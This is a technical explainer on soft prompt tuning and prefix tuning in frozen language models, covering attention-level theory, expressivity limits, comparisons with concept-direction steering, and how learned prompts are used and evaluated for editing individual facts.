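# Soft prompt tuning as knowledge editing, and whether learned prompts follow a model's concept directions

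## Soft prompts, frozen weights and concept directions

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trainable vectors placed before a language model's input. Training changes only these vectors, not the model's own parameters, or weights. Engineers first used soft prompts to adapt one large model to many tasks without storing a full copy of it for each. Researchers have since used them to change a model's answers to factual questions, though the better-known method is to rewrite some of the weights. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained networks, has linked concepts such as truth or sentiment to directions in the space of a model's internal activations. There is far less evidence on whether soft prompts work by pushing activations along those directions.

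### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. The unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" has eight tokens if each word counts as one, though a real tokenizer may well split "Eiffel" into pieces. The model replaces each token with its vector from an embedding table, which holds one vector for every vocabulary entry. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The sentence therefore enters that model as a matrix of 8 rows and 4,096 columns.

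From there each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, up through the layers (32 of them in this model). Every layer adds two terms to it. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update as

$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

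The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Attention moves information between positions. Three weight matrices turn each position's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update the last token, "of", an attention head takes the dot product of the query at "of" with the key at every position up to that point, and uses the results to weight an average of the values:

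$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. If the query at "of" fits the key at "Tower" closely, much of the value at "Tower" ends up in the stream at "of". The traffic runs one way, since a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at "of" into a score for every vocabulary entry, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A model that has learned the fact gives "Paris" most of the probability.

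### Training the prompt and leaving the model alone

Soft prompt tuning adds positions to the front of this computation. If $X$ is the embedded sentence and $P$ is a matrix of $m$ vectors with the same width $d$ as the embeddings, the model receives $[P; X]$, which has $m + 8$ rows instead of 8. The rows of $P$ need not equal the embedding of any word. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) describes soft tokens as skipping the embedding matrix and going straight into the model's context. The frozen weights then turn them into keys and values, as they do for any other position, and the words of the sentence attend to them.

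Suppose someone wants the model to complete the sentence with "Rome". The training set $D$ holds pairs of an input $x$ and a wanted output $y$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid [P; E(x)],\, y_{<t}\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $E$ for the embedding lookup. With this one pair, and "Rome" as one token, the loss is $-\log p_\theta(\text{Rome})$. It stands at about 4.6 while "Rome" has a probability of 1% and drops to about 0.1 at 90%. Gradient descent repeats the step $P \leftarrow P - \eta\,\nabla_P \mathcal{L}$, with a small step size $\eta$, and never touches $\theta$.

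Frozen weights still take part in training, because the gradient of the loss with respect to $P$ has to be computed backwards from the output through all 32 layers. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which applies soft prompts to models that take images as well as text, compares this with LoRA, which puts a small trainable adapter in every layer. The backward path is the same in both, but a soft prompt is trainable only at the input, the far end of that path, and according to the paper it gives the optimiser less leverage than LoRA does.

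The prompt is also very small. With $m = 16$ and $d = 4{,}096$, it has 65,536 numbers, about one for every 122,000 of the model's 8 billion weights. At two bytes per number, the prompt takes up 128 kilobytes and the model 16 gigabytes.

The loss does not penalize changes to the model's other answers. If $D$ contains only the Eiffel Tower sentence, a prompt that makes the model answer "Rome" to every question about a building does as well as one that changes only the answer about the Eiffel Tower. A narrower edit requires training examples of answers that should stay the same, or an added loss term that penalizes changing them.

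### Text prompts, prefixes and steering vectors

Three other methods also leave the weights alone, and they are easy to confuse with soft prompts.

Like a soft prompt, a text prompt such as "Answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome" adds positions at the front of the input, but its vectors must come from the embedding table. People write the prompt or search for a good wording, and no gradient step adjusts its vectors.

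In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) train the keys and values of the added positions at every layer, whereas with a soft prompt the frozen layers compute everything above the input. Prefix tuning therefore trains more parameters per position. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) lists 8 key/value heads for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. At 128 numbers per head, each of the 32 layers needs 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value. One prefix position therefore takes 65,536 numbers, which happens to be as many as the whole sixteen-vector soft prompt.

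In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) cite as an advantage of soft prompts that the network can adjust the prompt's intermediate representations to each input. This is true of T5, the model they used, because its encoder attends in both directions. It is not true of a model like Llama 3 when the prompt comes before the question. The soft prompt positions cannot attend to the question, so their keys and values are the same for every question, and only how later tokens attend to them varies.

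A steering vector is a vector that the experimenter adds to the residual stream of existing tokens, at a chosen layer, to change the model's behaviour. It adds no positions. The experimenter usually computes it from examples, though some methods optimise it. The distinction between adding a position and shifting an existing one is not absolute. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a mild condition and with the rest of the context held fixed, some displacement of an existing token's vector gives exactly the attention-head output that an extra prompt token would have given. The proof covers one layer at a time, and they leave open whether the equivalence holds for a whole model.

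| Method | Where it intervenes | What training changes | Size for Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Input, as ordinary tokens | Nothing | No trained numbers |
| Soft prompt, 16 vectors | Input embeddings, new positions | The vectors in $P$ | 65,536 |
| Prefix tuning, 16 positions | Keys and values at every layer, new positions | Those keys and values | 1,048,576 |
| Steering vector, one layer | Residual stream, existing positions | Usually nothing; it comes from averaged activations | 4,096 |

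### The results of 2021

Both founding papers measured how well a frozen model does a task, and neither tested whether a prompt could change a fact. Li and Liang trained prefixes for GPT-2 to turn tables of data into sentences and for BART to summarise news articles. On a set of restaurant descriptions, a prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as the model scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, against 68.2 for full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. On summaries, the prefix scored lower than full fine-tuning, 35.05 against 37.25 on a similar measure. Li and Liang also tried training the input vectors alone, which is essentially soft prompt tuning. The restaurant score fell to 62.2 with ten vectors, and using twenty did not improve it.

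Lester and colleagues got better results from the same idea with larger models. They trained soft prompts for T5 models of five sizes on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The prompts did much worse than full fine-tuning in small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 11 billion parameters the prompts matched full fine-tuning with over 20,000 times fewer task-specific parameters, and even a single trained vector gave strong results. The two papers are compatible, since Li and Liang's restaurant result came from a model of about 345 million parameters. But size may not be the whole explanation, because Li and Liang's task was to write sentences, while the SuperGLUE tasks mostly involve picking a label. Lester and colleagues also gave the models 100,000 steps of ordinary next-token training before training the prompts, because T5's original training had taught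 it to fill gaps marked by special tokens. Without that step, only the largest model and one other worked well.

Later assessments are more cautious. Berthon and colleagues report that soft prompts rival full fine-tuning in some settings, if the new task is close enough to the model's pre-training data. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) rates adaptation methods on eight criteria and rates soft prompt tuning well on reliability and data efficiency. Editing a single fact also depends on specificity, meaning a targeted change with little effect on unrelated behaviour, and the paper rates soft prompt tuning as mixed or under-explored on that criterion.

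### Estimating a concept direction

A concept direction is a vector in activation space whose presence goes with a concept. The commonest estimate is a subtraction. Collect activations from examples that have the concept and from examples that lack it, average each group, and take the difference:

$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

As an invented example, suppose activations have two coordinates. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" gives $(3, 2)$ and "The Colosseum is in Rome" gives $(5, 4)$, so the true statements average $(4, 3)$. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" gives $(1, 2)$ and "The Colosseum is in Paris" gives $(1, 4)$, so the false ones average $(1, 3)$. The difference is $(3, 0)$. The second coordinate, which tracks the landmark, cancels because both landmarks appear in both groups. Adding $(3, 0)$ to the false Eiffel Tower statement moves it to $(4, 2)$, among the true ones.

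*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) examined LLaMA-2 models' activations on large sets of statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". In the larger models, the activations for true and false statements separated along one direction. The direction found for one topic often worked for another, but the directions for statements and for their negations could be nearly perpendicular.

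Such an estimate needs many examples to be stable. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts from synthetic stories. Directions computed from eight stories on each side sorted new stories well, but two directions for the same concept, computed from separate sets of that size, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones; in thousands of dimensions, two random vectors usually have a similarity near 0.) With 128 stories on each side, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. A direction also depends on the choice of opposite, so Scherbakov and colleagues define it by the pair of concepts rather than by a single concept. "In Paris" set against "in Rome" need not give the same vector as "in Paris" set against "in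 the countryside".

This work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. It is still unproven, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, criticize much of the literature for assuming it without testing it. The strong version, that every feature a network uses is linear, has counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and numbers for addition in a spiral. The weak version, that some features are linear, has plenty of support but is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Their survey includes a study of factual knowledge in which researchers found linear representations in two models for relations whose terms often occur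 together in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive. Ostermann and colleagues say that steering needs only approximate linearity, in enough places to be useful.

### Predicting a concept and changing behaviour

A direction can predict a concept without having any influence on the output. Marks and Tegmark compared the difference of means with logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier. The two were about equally accurate, but intervening with the difference of means changed the model's answers more. Their explanation is that logistic regression tilts away from any second feature that overlaps with the concept, which helps separate the examples but leaves a vector that no longer lies along the concept. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for such experiments, reproduced the causal effect. It scored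 the shift in the model's preference between TRUE and FALSE at 0.88 for adding the direction to false statements and 0.98 for subtracting it from true ones, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97.

Other directions fail this test. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. One of them, in a small Qwen model, predicted these flips significantly better than chance, with a validation score of 0.632, but removing it from the activations changed nothing. Removing another, which scored 0.710, also changed nothing. Removing a third, which scored 0.778, cut flips by 4.8 percentage points. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), most domain-specific truth directions made a model somewhat more truthful when added, but the general direction made it less truthful.

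A direction that works on average may not be the only one that does. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed steering vectors from the same data under seven prompt formats. All seven vectors shifted behaviour the intended way on average, yet the cosine similarity between pairs ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07. Depending on the format, between 29% and 43% of test cases moved the wrong way. This complicates comparing a soft prompt's effect with a single direction for a concept.

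For soft prompts, then, there are two things to find out. A knowledge edit is an intervention that aims to change a model's answer about one fact, and about what follows from it, while leaving other answers alone. After a good one the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Italy as well as in Rome, and would still place the Louvre in Paris. Does a learned prompt achieve that, or does it only make "Rome" a likelier word? The other question concerns the mechanism. Adding $P$ changes the activation at "of" in layer $\ell$ by an induced shift,

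$$\Delta h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)}([P; X]) - h^{(\ell)}(X).$$

Does this shift follow concept directions, as a steering vector does by construction, or does the prompt produce the new answer in some other way?

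## What a prefix can change inside a frozen model

The shift starts in the attention heads, because only attention moves information from the prompt's positions to the words of the sentence. With one head and one extra vector, the shift can be written exactly and looks much like steering, but the resemblance weakens with more vectors, heads and layers.

### One head and one extra vector

For example, an attention head at the last word of a text with two content tokens might give them unnormalised weights $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$, where $w_j$ is the $a_j$ of the attention formula above. The tokens then receive shares of 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the head outputs $(0.75, 0.25)$.

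Adding a prefix vector with a weight of 1 raises the total from 4 to 5. The content tokens' shares become 0.6 and 0.2, and the prefix gets the remaining 0.2. The prefix affects the content tokens' shares only by enlarging the denominator, so the ratio between them is still 3 to 1.

For a prefix with weight $w_p$ and value $v_p$, and an old output $o$, the general form is

$$o' = \frac{w_p v_p + \sum_j w_j v_j}{w_p + \sum_j w_j} = (1-a)\,o + a\,v_p, \qquad a = \frac{w_p}{w_p + \sum_j w_j}.$$

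The second step uses $\sum_j w_j v_j = o \sum_j w_j$. Here $a$ is the share of attention on the prefix. With $v_p = (0, 2)$ and $a = 0.2$, the new output is $0.8 \times (0.75, 0.25) + 0.2 \times (0, 2) = (0.6, 0.6)$.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) built a theory of prompting on this formula in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*. A prefix cannot change the relative attention over the content and can only bias the head's output in a fixed direction. Both predictions held when they applied a prefix to the first layer of LLaMA.

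The direction is fixed because the frozen value matrix maps the same prefix vector to the same $v_p$ whatever the text. Only the strength $a$ varies, depending on how well the current query matches the prefix's key. A steering vector also adds a fixed direction, but the experimenter sets its strength. This similarity is a reason to expect learned prefixes to align with concept directions. If the model has a direction that makes "Rome" more likely, a prefix vector whose value points that way would lower the loss. But $v_p$ need not be a concept direction, because any vector that lowers the loss would also work.

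Even here, the prefix also differs slightly from steering, because the head shrinks the old output as well as adding the new term. The net change is therefore $a(v_p - o)$. In the example, this is $(-0.15, 0.35)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with $v_p$. If the two content tokens swap weights, the old output is $(0.25, 0.75)$ and the change is $(-0.05, 0.25)$, with a similarity of 0.98. So a prefix vector pulls every output towards one fixed point, whereas steering adds the same vector to every output. The difference matters less as $v_p$ gets longer relative to $o$.

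The prefix is never quite neutral. An exponential is always positive, so $a$ is above zero, and even a prefix whose value is $(0, 0)$ would turn $(0.75, 0.25)$ into $(0.6, 0.2)$. Unlike LoRA in its usual form, prefix tuning does not start training from exactly the frozen model, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, a technical report that has not been peer reviewed.

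### More vectors, more heads, more layers

The formula has the same form with several prefix vectors. Jiang, Mao and colleagues write the output as $1-\lambda$ times the original attention plus $\lambda$ times attention over the prefix alone (*Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective*, 2023). Attention over the prefix is now a weighted average of the prefix vectors' values, so its direction can depend on the query. Suppose two prefix vectors have values $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$. A query that weights them 3 to 1 gets $(0.5, 1.5)$, and a query that weights them 1 to 3 gets $(1.5, 0.5)$. The cosine similarity between these two averages is only 0.6.

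Sixteen prefix vectors could in principle shift an attention head's output anywhere in a sixteen-dimensional subspace. But in the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention over the prefix positions stayed nearly constant across inputs, so each prefix shifted the output in close to a single direction. They suspect a conflict in training, because each prefix vector has to produce both a key that attracts attention and a value that shifts the output in the right direction. If they are right, the conflict should affect soft prompts too, since each soft prompt vector passes through both the key and value matrices. It would be weaker where training sets keys and values separately.

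A layer also has many heads, each with its own $a$ and $v_p$, and the layer adds up their contributions. Even one prefix vector therefore adds several directions to the residual stream, in proportions that vary with the text.

Depth makes the largest difference. The formula assumes that the content tokens' queries and keys are what they were before, and this is only true in the first layer. By the second, the prefix has already changed the vectors that the queries and keys come from. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let $x_i$ be the first layer's output at position $i$ without the prefix, $\mu$ the prefix's value in that layer, and $H$ the product of the second layer's query and key matrices. With the prefix, $x_i$ becomes $(1-a_i)x_i + a_i\mu$, and the second layer's score for position $i$ attending to position $j$ becomes, up to a constant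 factor,

$$(1-a_i)(1-a_j)\,x_i^\top H x_j + a_i(1-a_j)\,\mu^\top H x_j + (1-a_i)a_j\,x_i^\top H\mu + a_i a_j\,\mu^\top H\mu.$$

The first term is the old score, scaled down. The second depends on the content at $j$, so the prefix can favour some content tokens over others. If it raises the second token's score by 1.1 more than the first token's, the old ratio of 3 to 1 becomes roughly 1 to 1, because $e^{1.1} \approx 3$. But none of the new terms depends on the contents of both positions at once. A prefix can therefore increase attention to certain kinds of token, but it cannot give the head a new rule for matching queries to keys. Full fine-tuning can, because it changes $H$. The derivation leaves out the MLPs, which are nonlinear and complicate the analysis.

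Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, measured attention in large language models and found that prefix tuning changes the patterns significantly, and more so as the prefix gets longer. This is consistent with the one-head formula, which they also use, but it makes fixed attention a poor explanation for prefix tuning's weak results on modern models, where they found that it consistently trailed LoRA with a similar number of new parameters. It is harder to tell how much of the change is in the ratios between content tokens, because they attribute the growth with length to a larger $a$, which also dilutes attention to the content without altering any ratio.

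Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results to a trade-off between the prefix and the input, whose shares of attention sum to 1. If every position had equal weight, sixteen prefix positions would take two thirds of the attention in front of the eight-token Eiffel Tower sentence, but only 1.6% in front of 1,000 tokens. The output would depend too little on the question in the short case and too little on the prefix in the long case. Training can partly compensate by increasing the weight on each prefix position, but that leaves even less attention for short inputs. This suggests that a knowledge edit might damage unrelated answers when questions are short and fade when the context is long, though Wang and colleagues tested neither.

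They stop the prefix from competing with the input for attention. They keep the original attention output at full strength and add a term $\phi(q)^\top M$, where $M$ is a trainable matrix and $\phi$ is a fixed function of the query. Across six few-shot settings, this beat ordinary prefix tuning by 29.4% on average and LoRA by 8.1%. The result is consistent with their diagnosis, but the gain could also come from the matrix making the method more expressive.

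### When a soft prompt is also a prefix

Most of this theory concerns prefix tuning, but it also applies to soft prompts in a model like Llama 3 when the prompt comes first, because the soft prompt can be converted exactly into a prefix. The conversion involves running the frozen model on the soft prompt, recording the keys and values at the prompt's positions in every layer, and installing them as a prefix. These keys and values don't depend on the question, so every word of the question attends to the same ones as before, and the model gives the same output.

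A prefix usually can't be converted into a soft prompt, because prefix tuning can set the keys and values of layer 20 independently of those of layer 19, while a soft prompt is limited to what the frozen layers compute from it. Petrov and colleagues therefore rank text prompts below soft prompts and soft prompts below prefix tuning. Li and Liang had found the same order in their experiments. They also found that performance improved with prefix length up to about 10 positions for turning tables into sentences and 200 for summaries, then dropped slightly.

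Any limit on prefix tuning therefore also applies to soft prompts of this kind, but a proof that prefix tuning can do something may not hold for them.

The exact conversion fails when prompt positions can attend to the question. This happens in T5's encoder, and in any model when the soft prompt comes after the question. Above the first layer, the prompt's keys and values then differ from question to question, so no fixed prefix can reproduce them for every question. Jiang and colleagues include an explicit term for this flow of information from content to prompt. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether soft prompts placed after the text are more powerful than those placed before it.

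In practice, soft prompts can produce more distinct outputs than text prompts of the same length. Petrov and colleagues tried each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 vocabulary tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. By varying a single soft vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, even though their search was not exhaustive.

### Selecting a skill and learning one

Petrov and colleagues tested these limits on very small transformers trained on number tasks. A model with one layer and one head learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of sequences entirely right. Full fine-tuning on descending order reached 85% accuracy, while a one-vector prefix scored 0%. The prefix failed because the head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and a prefix cannot reverse that in a one-layer model.

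Another model had four heads and learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding 1 to each digit and adding 2 to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task applied, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A separate prefix for each task raised accuracy to between 90% and 98%. The prefixes also made the activations at the last input position fall into four clusters, whereas before those activations did not predict which task the model would perform. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer works out all four answers in parallel, and that the prefix shifts a part of the residual stream that determines which answer the MLP uses.

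This is close to what we would expect if soft prompts work by steering, with "which task" as the concept. But the evidence is limited, because the clusters come from plots of two randomly chosen dimensions, and the plots do not compare the prefix's shift with a task direction estimated another way.

Prefixes could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a ten-vector prefix reached 93% on a new task, sorting into ascending order and then adding 1. The same method reached 1% on another new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. Two layers with two heads can solve this counting task exactly, so it is not inherently hard. The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain the failure either, because in a four-layer model, LoRA on the MLPs alone reached 92%, while a prefix with exactly as many trainable parameters scored 0%.

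The results suggest that a prefix can select and combine skills the model learned in pretraining but has trouble adding a skill that needs new attention patterns. It is uncertain how far this extends. In October 2023, Petrov and colleagues wrote that prefix tuning is strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning and cannot learn tasks that need new attention patterns. Their April 2024 revision softened both claims, calling prefix tuning "potentially less expressive" and saying it "may not be able to" learn such tasks. They also caution that their experiments are mostly toy problems, and that models trained on very large datasets may have learned far more skills that a prefix could use.

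### Universal approximation, and what it assumes

Between those two versions, the same three researchers published a result that looks like the opposite. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a suitable prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function on a hypersphere as closely as desired.

The construction works like a table with interpolation. One part of each prefix vector marks a location on the sphere, and the other holds the function's desired output there. For an input $x$ and a location $p$, the attention weight $\exp(\lambda\, x^\top p)$ is large when $x$ is close to $p$, so the head returns an average of the stored outputs, dominated by those nearest to $x$. Raising $\lambda$ gives the nearest locations more of the weight, and adding vectors makes the table finer. The construction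 needs a sphere because the dot product measures closeness only among vectors of equal length. This requirement has some basis in practice, since the normalisation step in many transformers puts activations on a sphere.

This proof does not require the prefix to change attention over the content. *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov's doctoral thesis (2025), uses this fact to reconcile the two results. The prefix achieves universality through its own many vectors and leaves the attention ratios among content tokens unchanged. This is the limiting case of a prefix with several vectors, in which the average over the prefix varies freely with the query, so the head's output no longer moves in even roughly one fixed direction.

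The theorem also assumes a great deal that an engineer with a trained model does not have:

- The "pretrained" weights are ones that Petrov and colleagues construct for the purpose. They prove that some frozen model can be steered to any function in the class, not that Llama 3 can. Their earlier paper has a counterexample for arbitrary weights: if an MLP multiplies everything by zero, no prefix can restore the lost information.
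- The prefix can be as long as necessary. On a sphere of dimension $m$, the length that they prove sufficient for an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$. At $m = 8$, the smallest case covered, halving the error multiplies it by about $10^{114}$. Shorter prefixes may well be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.
- For functions of whole sequences, the proof uses prefixes at many layers, with a depth that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. A soft prompt has no such freedom.
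- A suitable prefix exists, but the proof does not show that gradient descent would find it.

Later work has weakened the first assumption. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given the right soft prompt. They compute the prompt by solving linear systems, without any training, but there is a trade-off between the size of the prompt's vectors, their number and the width of the model. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* also proves universality for a one-layer, one-head transformer, and gives a lower bound on the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to memorise a dataset that is exponential in the required precision. Both constructions are very different from putting sixteen trained vectors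 in front of a language model.

### Two coins

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that a well-trained predictor learns a prior over possible tasks during pretraining, then updates it as Bayesian inference would, with the prompt as evidence. They tested this on coin flips, where the ideal predictions are known exactly.

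They trained small transformers and LSTMs (an older, recurrent kind of network) on sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a coin whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best prediction in this setting is Laplace's rule: after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is $(h+1)/(n+2)$.

One target was a single coin with a 0.2 chance of heads. The ideal predictor answers 0.2 every time, so the prompt has to keep the model's prediction at 0.2 whatever flips follow. No sequence of six real flips can do this. For example, after one head and five tails, Laplace's rule gives 0.25, and one more head moves it to 0.33. A soft prompt of six vectors reached optimal performance in both kinds of network. Its vectors lie outside the vocabulary and can put the network into internal states that no six flips produce.

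The other target was a mixture of two coins, one with a 0.2 probability of heads and one with a 0.8 probability. Each sequence uses a single coin for all its flips, picked at random with equal probability. The ideal predictor starts at a 0.5 probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds that it is the 0.8 coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4, so if the first flip is heads, the prediction rises to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. The prediction soon settles near 0.8 or 0.2.

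The table compares this with Laplace's rule, with and without a prefix of real flips. Each entry is the probability of heads on the next flip.

| Predictor | Before any flips | After 1 head | After 8 heads, 2 tails | After 2 heads, 8 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the two-coin mixture | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Laplace's rule, no prefix | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Prefix of 10 heads and 10 tails | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
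| Prefix of 8 heads and 2 tails | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

A balanced prefix strongly biases the model's predictions toward a fair coin, although neither coin is fair. A lopsided prefix gives good predictions for one coin and bad ones for the other. Without a prefix, the predictions are closer to correct, but they don't level off at the right value. After ten heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives a 0.92 probability of another head, when the correct probability is 0.80.

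No other sequence of flips can produce the mixture, even though both coins appeared in the pretraining data. Starting from a uniform prior, the belief about a coin's probability of heads $\tau$ after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is proportional to $\tau^h(1-\tau)^t$. After at least one flip, this curve has a single peak, at $h/(h+t)$. The mixture needs two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and zero probability everywhere else, because the coin must be one of those two.

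This proof does not cover soft prompts, because their vectors are not flips. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts improved the predictions but still could not optimally adapt the pretrained model to the mixture. Methods that tune the weights can, because they change how the model updates its state as flips arrive.

In the same experiments, soft prompts also made *untrained* transformers predict well. The Bayesian account does not explain this, because a network with random weights has no prior to update and no skills to select. The result agrees with Hsu and Lai's theorem, and it means that good performance under a soft prompt does not by itself prove that the model already had the ability. The effect does not extend to every task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which uses prefix tuning to test what information a model contains, a randomly initialised GPT-2 did barely better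 than always guessing the most common answer. Predicting a sequence of two symbols may be easy enough for random features to suffice.

It is unclear whether changing a fact falls within these limits. A language model's training data includes plenty of fiction and errors, so text in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome may be one of the possibilities that a prompt can select, like the single coin. The prompt must also keep every other answer the same, which may be more like the mixture. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what counts as a new task for the largest models, because nobody has an explicit description of what their training data covered.

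## Editing facts with learned prompts

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses three criteria, common in this field, to judge whether a prompt changes one fact and leaves the rest alone. Let $f$ be the original model, $f'$ the edited one, and $a_e$ the new answer to the edited question $q_e$.

- Reliability is the share of edited questions for which $f'(q_e) = a_e$. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" should now continue with "Rome".
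- Generality applies the same test to related questions, mainly rephrasings. "Which city do tourists visit to climb the Eiffel Tower?" should also get "Rome".
- Locality is the share of unrelated questions $q_l$ for which $f'(q_l) = f(q_l)$. "The Louvre is in the city of" should get whatever answer it got before.

Locality measures how closely the edited model matches the old model on unrelated facts, whether or not the old model was right. If the old model placed the Louvre in Lyon, a perfectly local edit to some other fact would preserve that mistake.

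An edit should also carry over to the facts that follow from it. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes under generality any question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, its country becomes Italy and the local language Italian, while its height stays the same and visitors still pay in euros. The edit leaves some consequences undetermined, such as whether the 1889 Paris world's fair, for which the tower was built, also moves to Rome.

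Papers also count correct answers differently. Chen and colleagues require the model to give the new answer, while others only require the new answer to be more probable than the old one. If the old answer is "Paris" and the new one is "Rome", a model that assigns 3% to "Rome", 2% to "Paris" and 40% to "Italy" passes the second test but fails the first, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

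### From criteria to a loss

Each criterion can become a term in the training loss. For a soft prompt $P$, the edit loss of Chen and colleagues is, in the notation used earlier,

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\log p_\theta(a_e \mid [P; E(q_e)]) - \log p_\theta(a_g \mid [P; E(q_g)]) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q_l)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid [P; E(q_l)])\big),$$

where $q_g$ is a rephrasing with answer $a_g$. The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate. It supplies the penalty on changed answers that the plain likelihood loss lacks.

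Suppose the frozen model gives "Paris" a 95% probability on the Louvre question, and we treat all other answers as one answer with the remaining 5%. If the prompt lowers "Paris" to 5%, the penalty is $0.95 \ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 \ln(0.05/0.95) \approx 2.65$. If it lowers "Paris" only to 94%, the penalty is about 0.001.

### The scope problem

This penalty covers only the unrelated questions in the training set. The prompt precedes every input and always receives some attention, so it affects all other questions too. More edits make this worse. With three vectors per fact, 10,000 edits would put 30,000 prompt positions in front of an eight-token question.

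The other remedy is to retrieve a prompt only when the question concerns its fact. The frozen model answers all other questions without a prompt, so those answers don't change. But if retrieval misses a question about the tower's location, the model still answers "Paris", however well the prompt works. Rephrasings are fairly easy to catch. "What is the tallest structure in Rome?" is harder because it depends on the edit without mentioning the tower.

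### A prompt for every entity

*Knowledge Prompts* (dos Santos, Dong and colleagues, 2022), the earliest of the three designs discussed here, keeps a separate soft prompt for each of 1.1 million entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Wikidata stores facts as triples, such as "Germany, capital, Berlin". A training step hides one of the two entities, places the other entity's prompt before the remaining text, and has a frozen T5 model predict the hidden name. The gradient updates only that prompt, so hiding "Berlin" trains the prompt for Germany. The aim was to memorise the data, so training ran for up to 200 passes over 23 million triples.

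To answer a question, the system runs an entity linker, software that finds the names of known entities in a text, and looks up the prompts for those entities. It uses a prompt only when the question names that prompt's entity, so a question that names only the Louvre does not trigger the Eiffel Tower's prompt.

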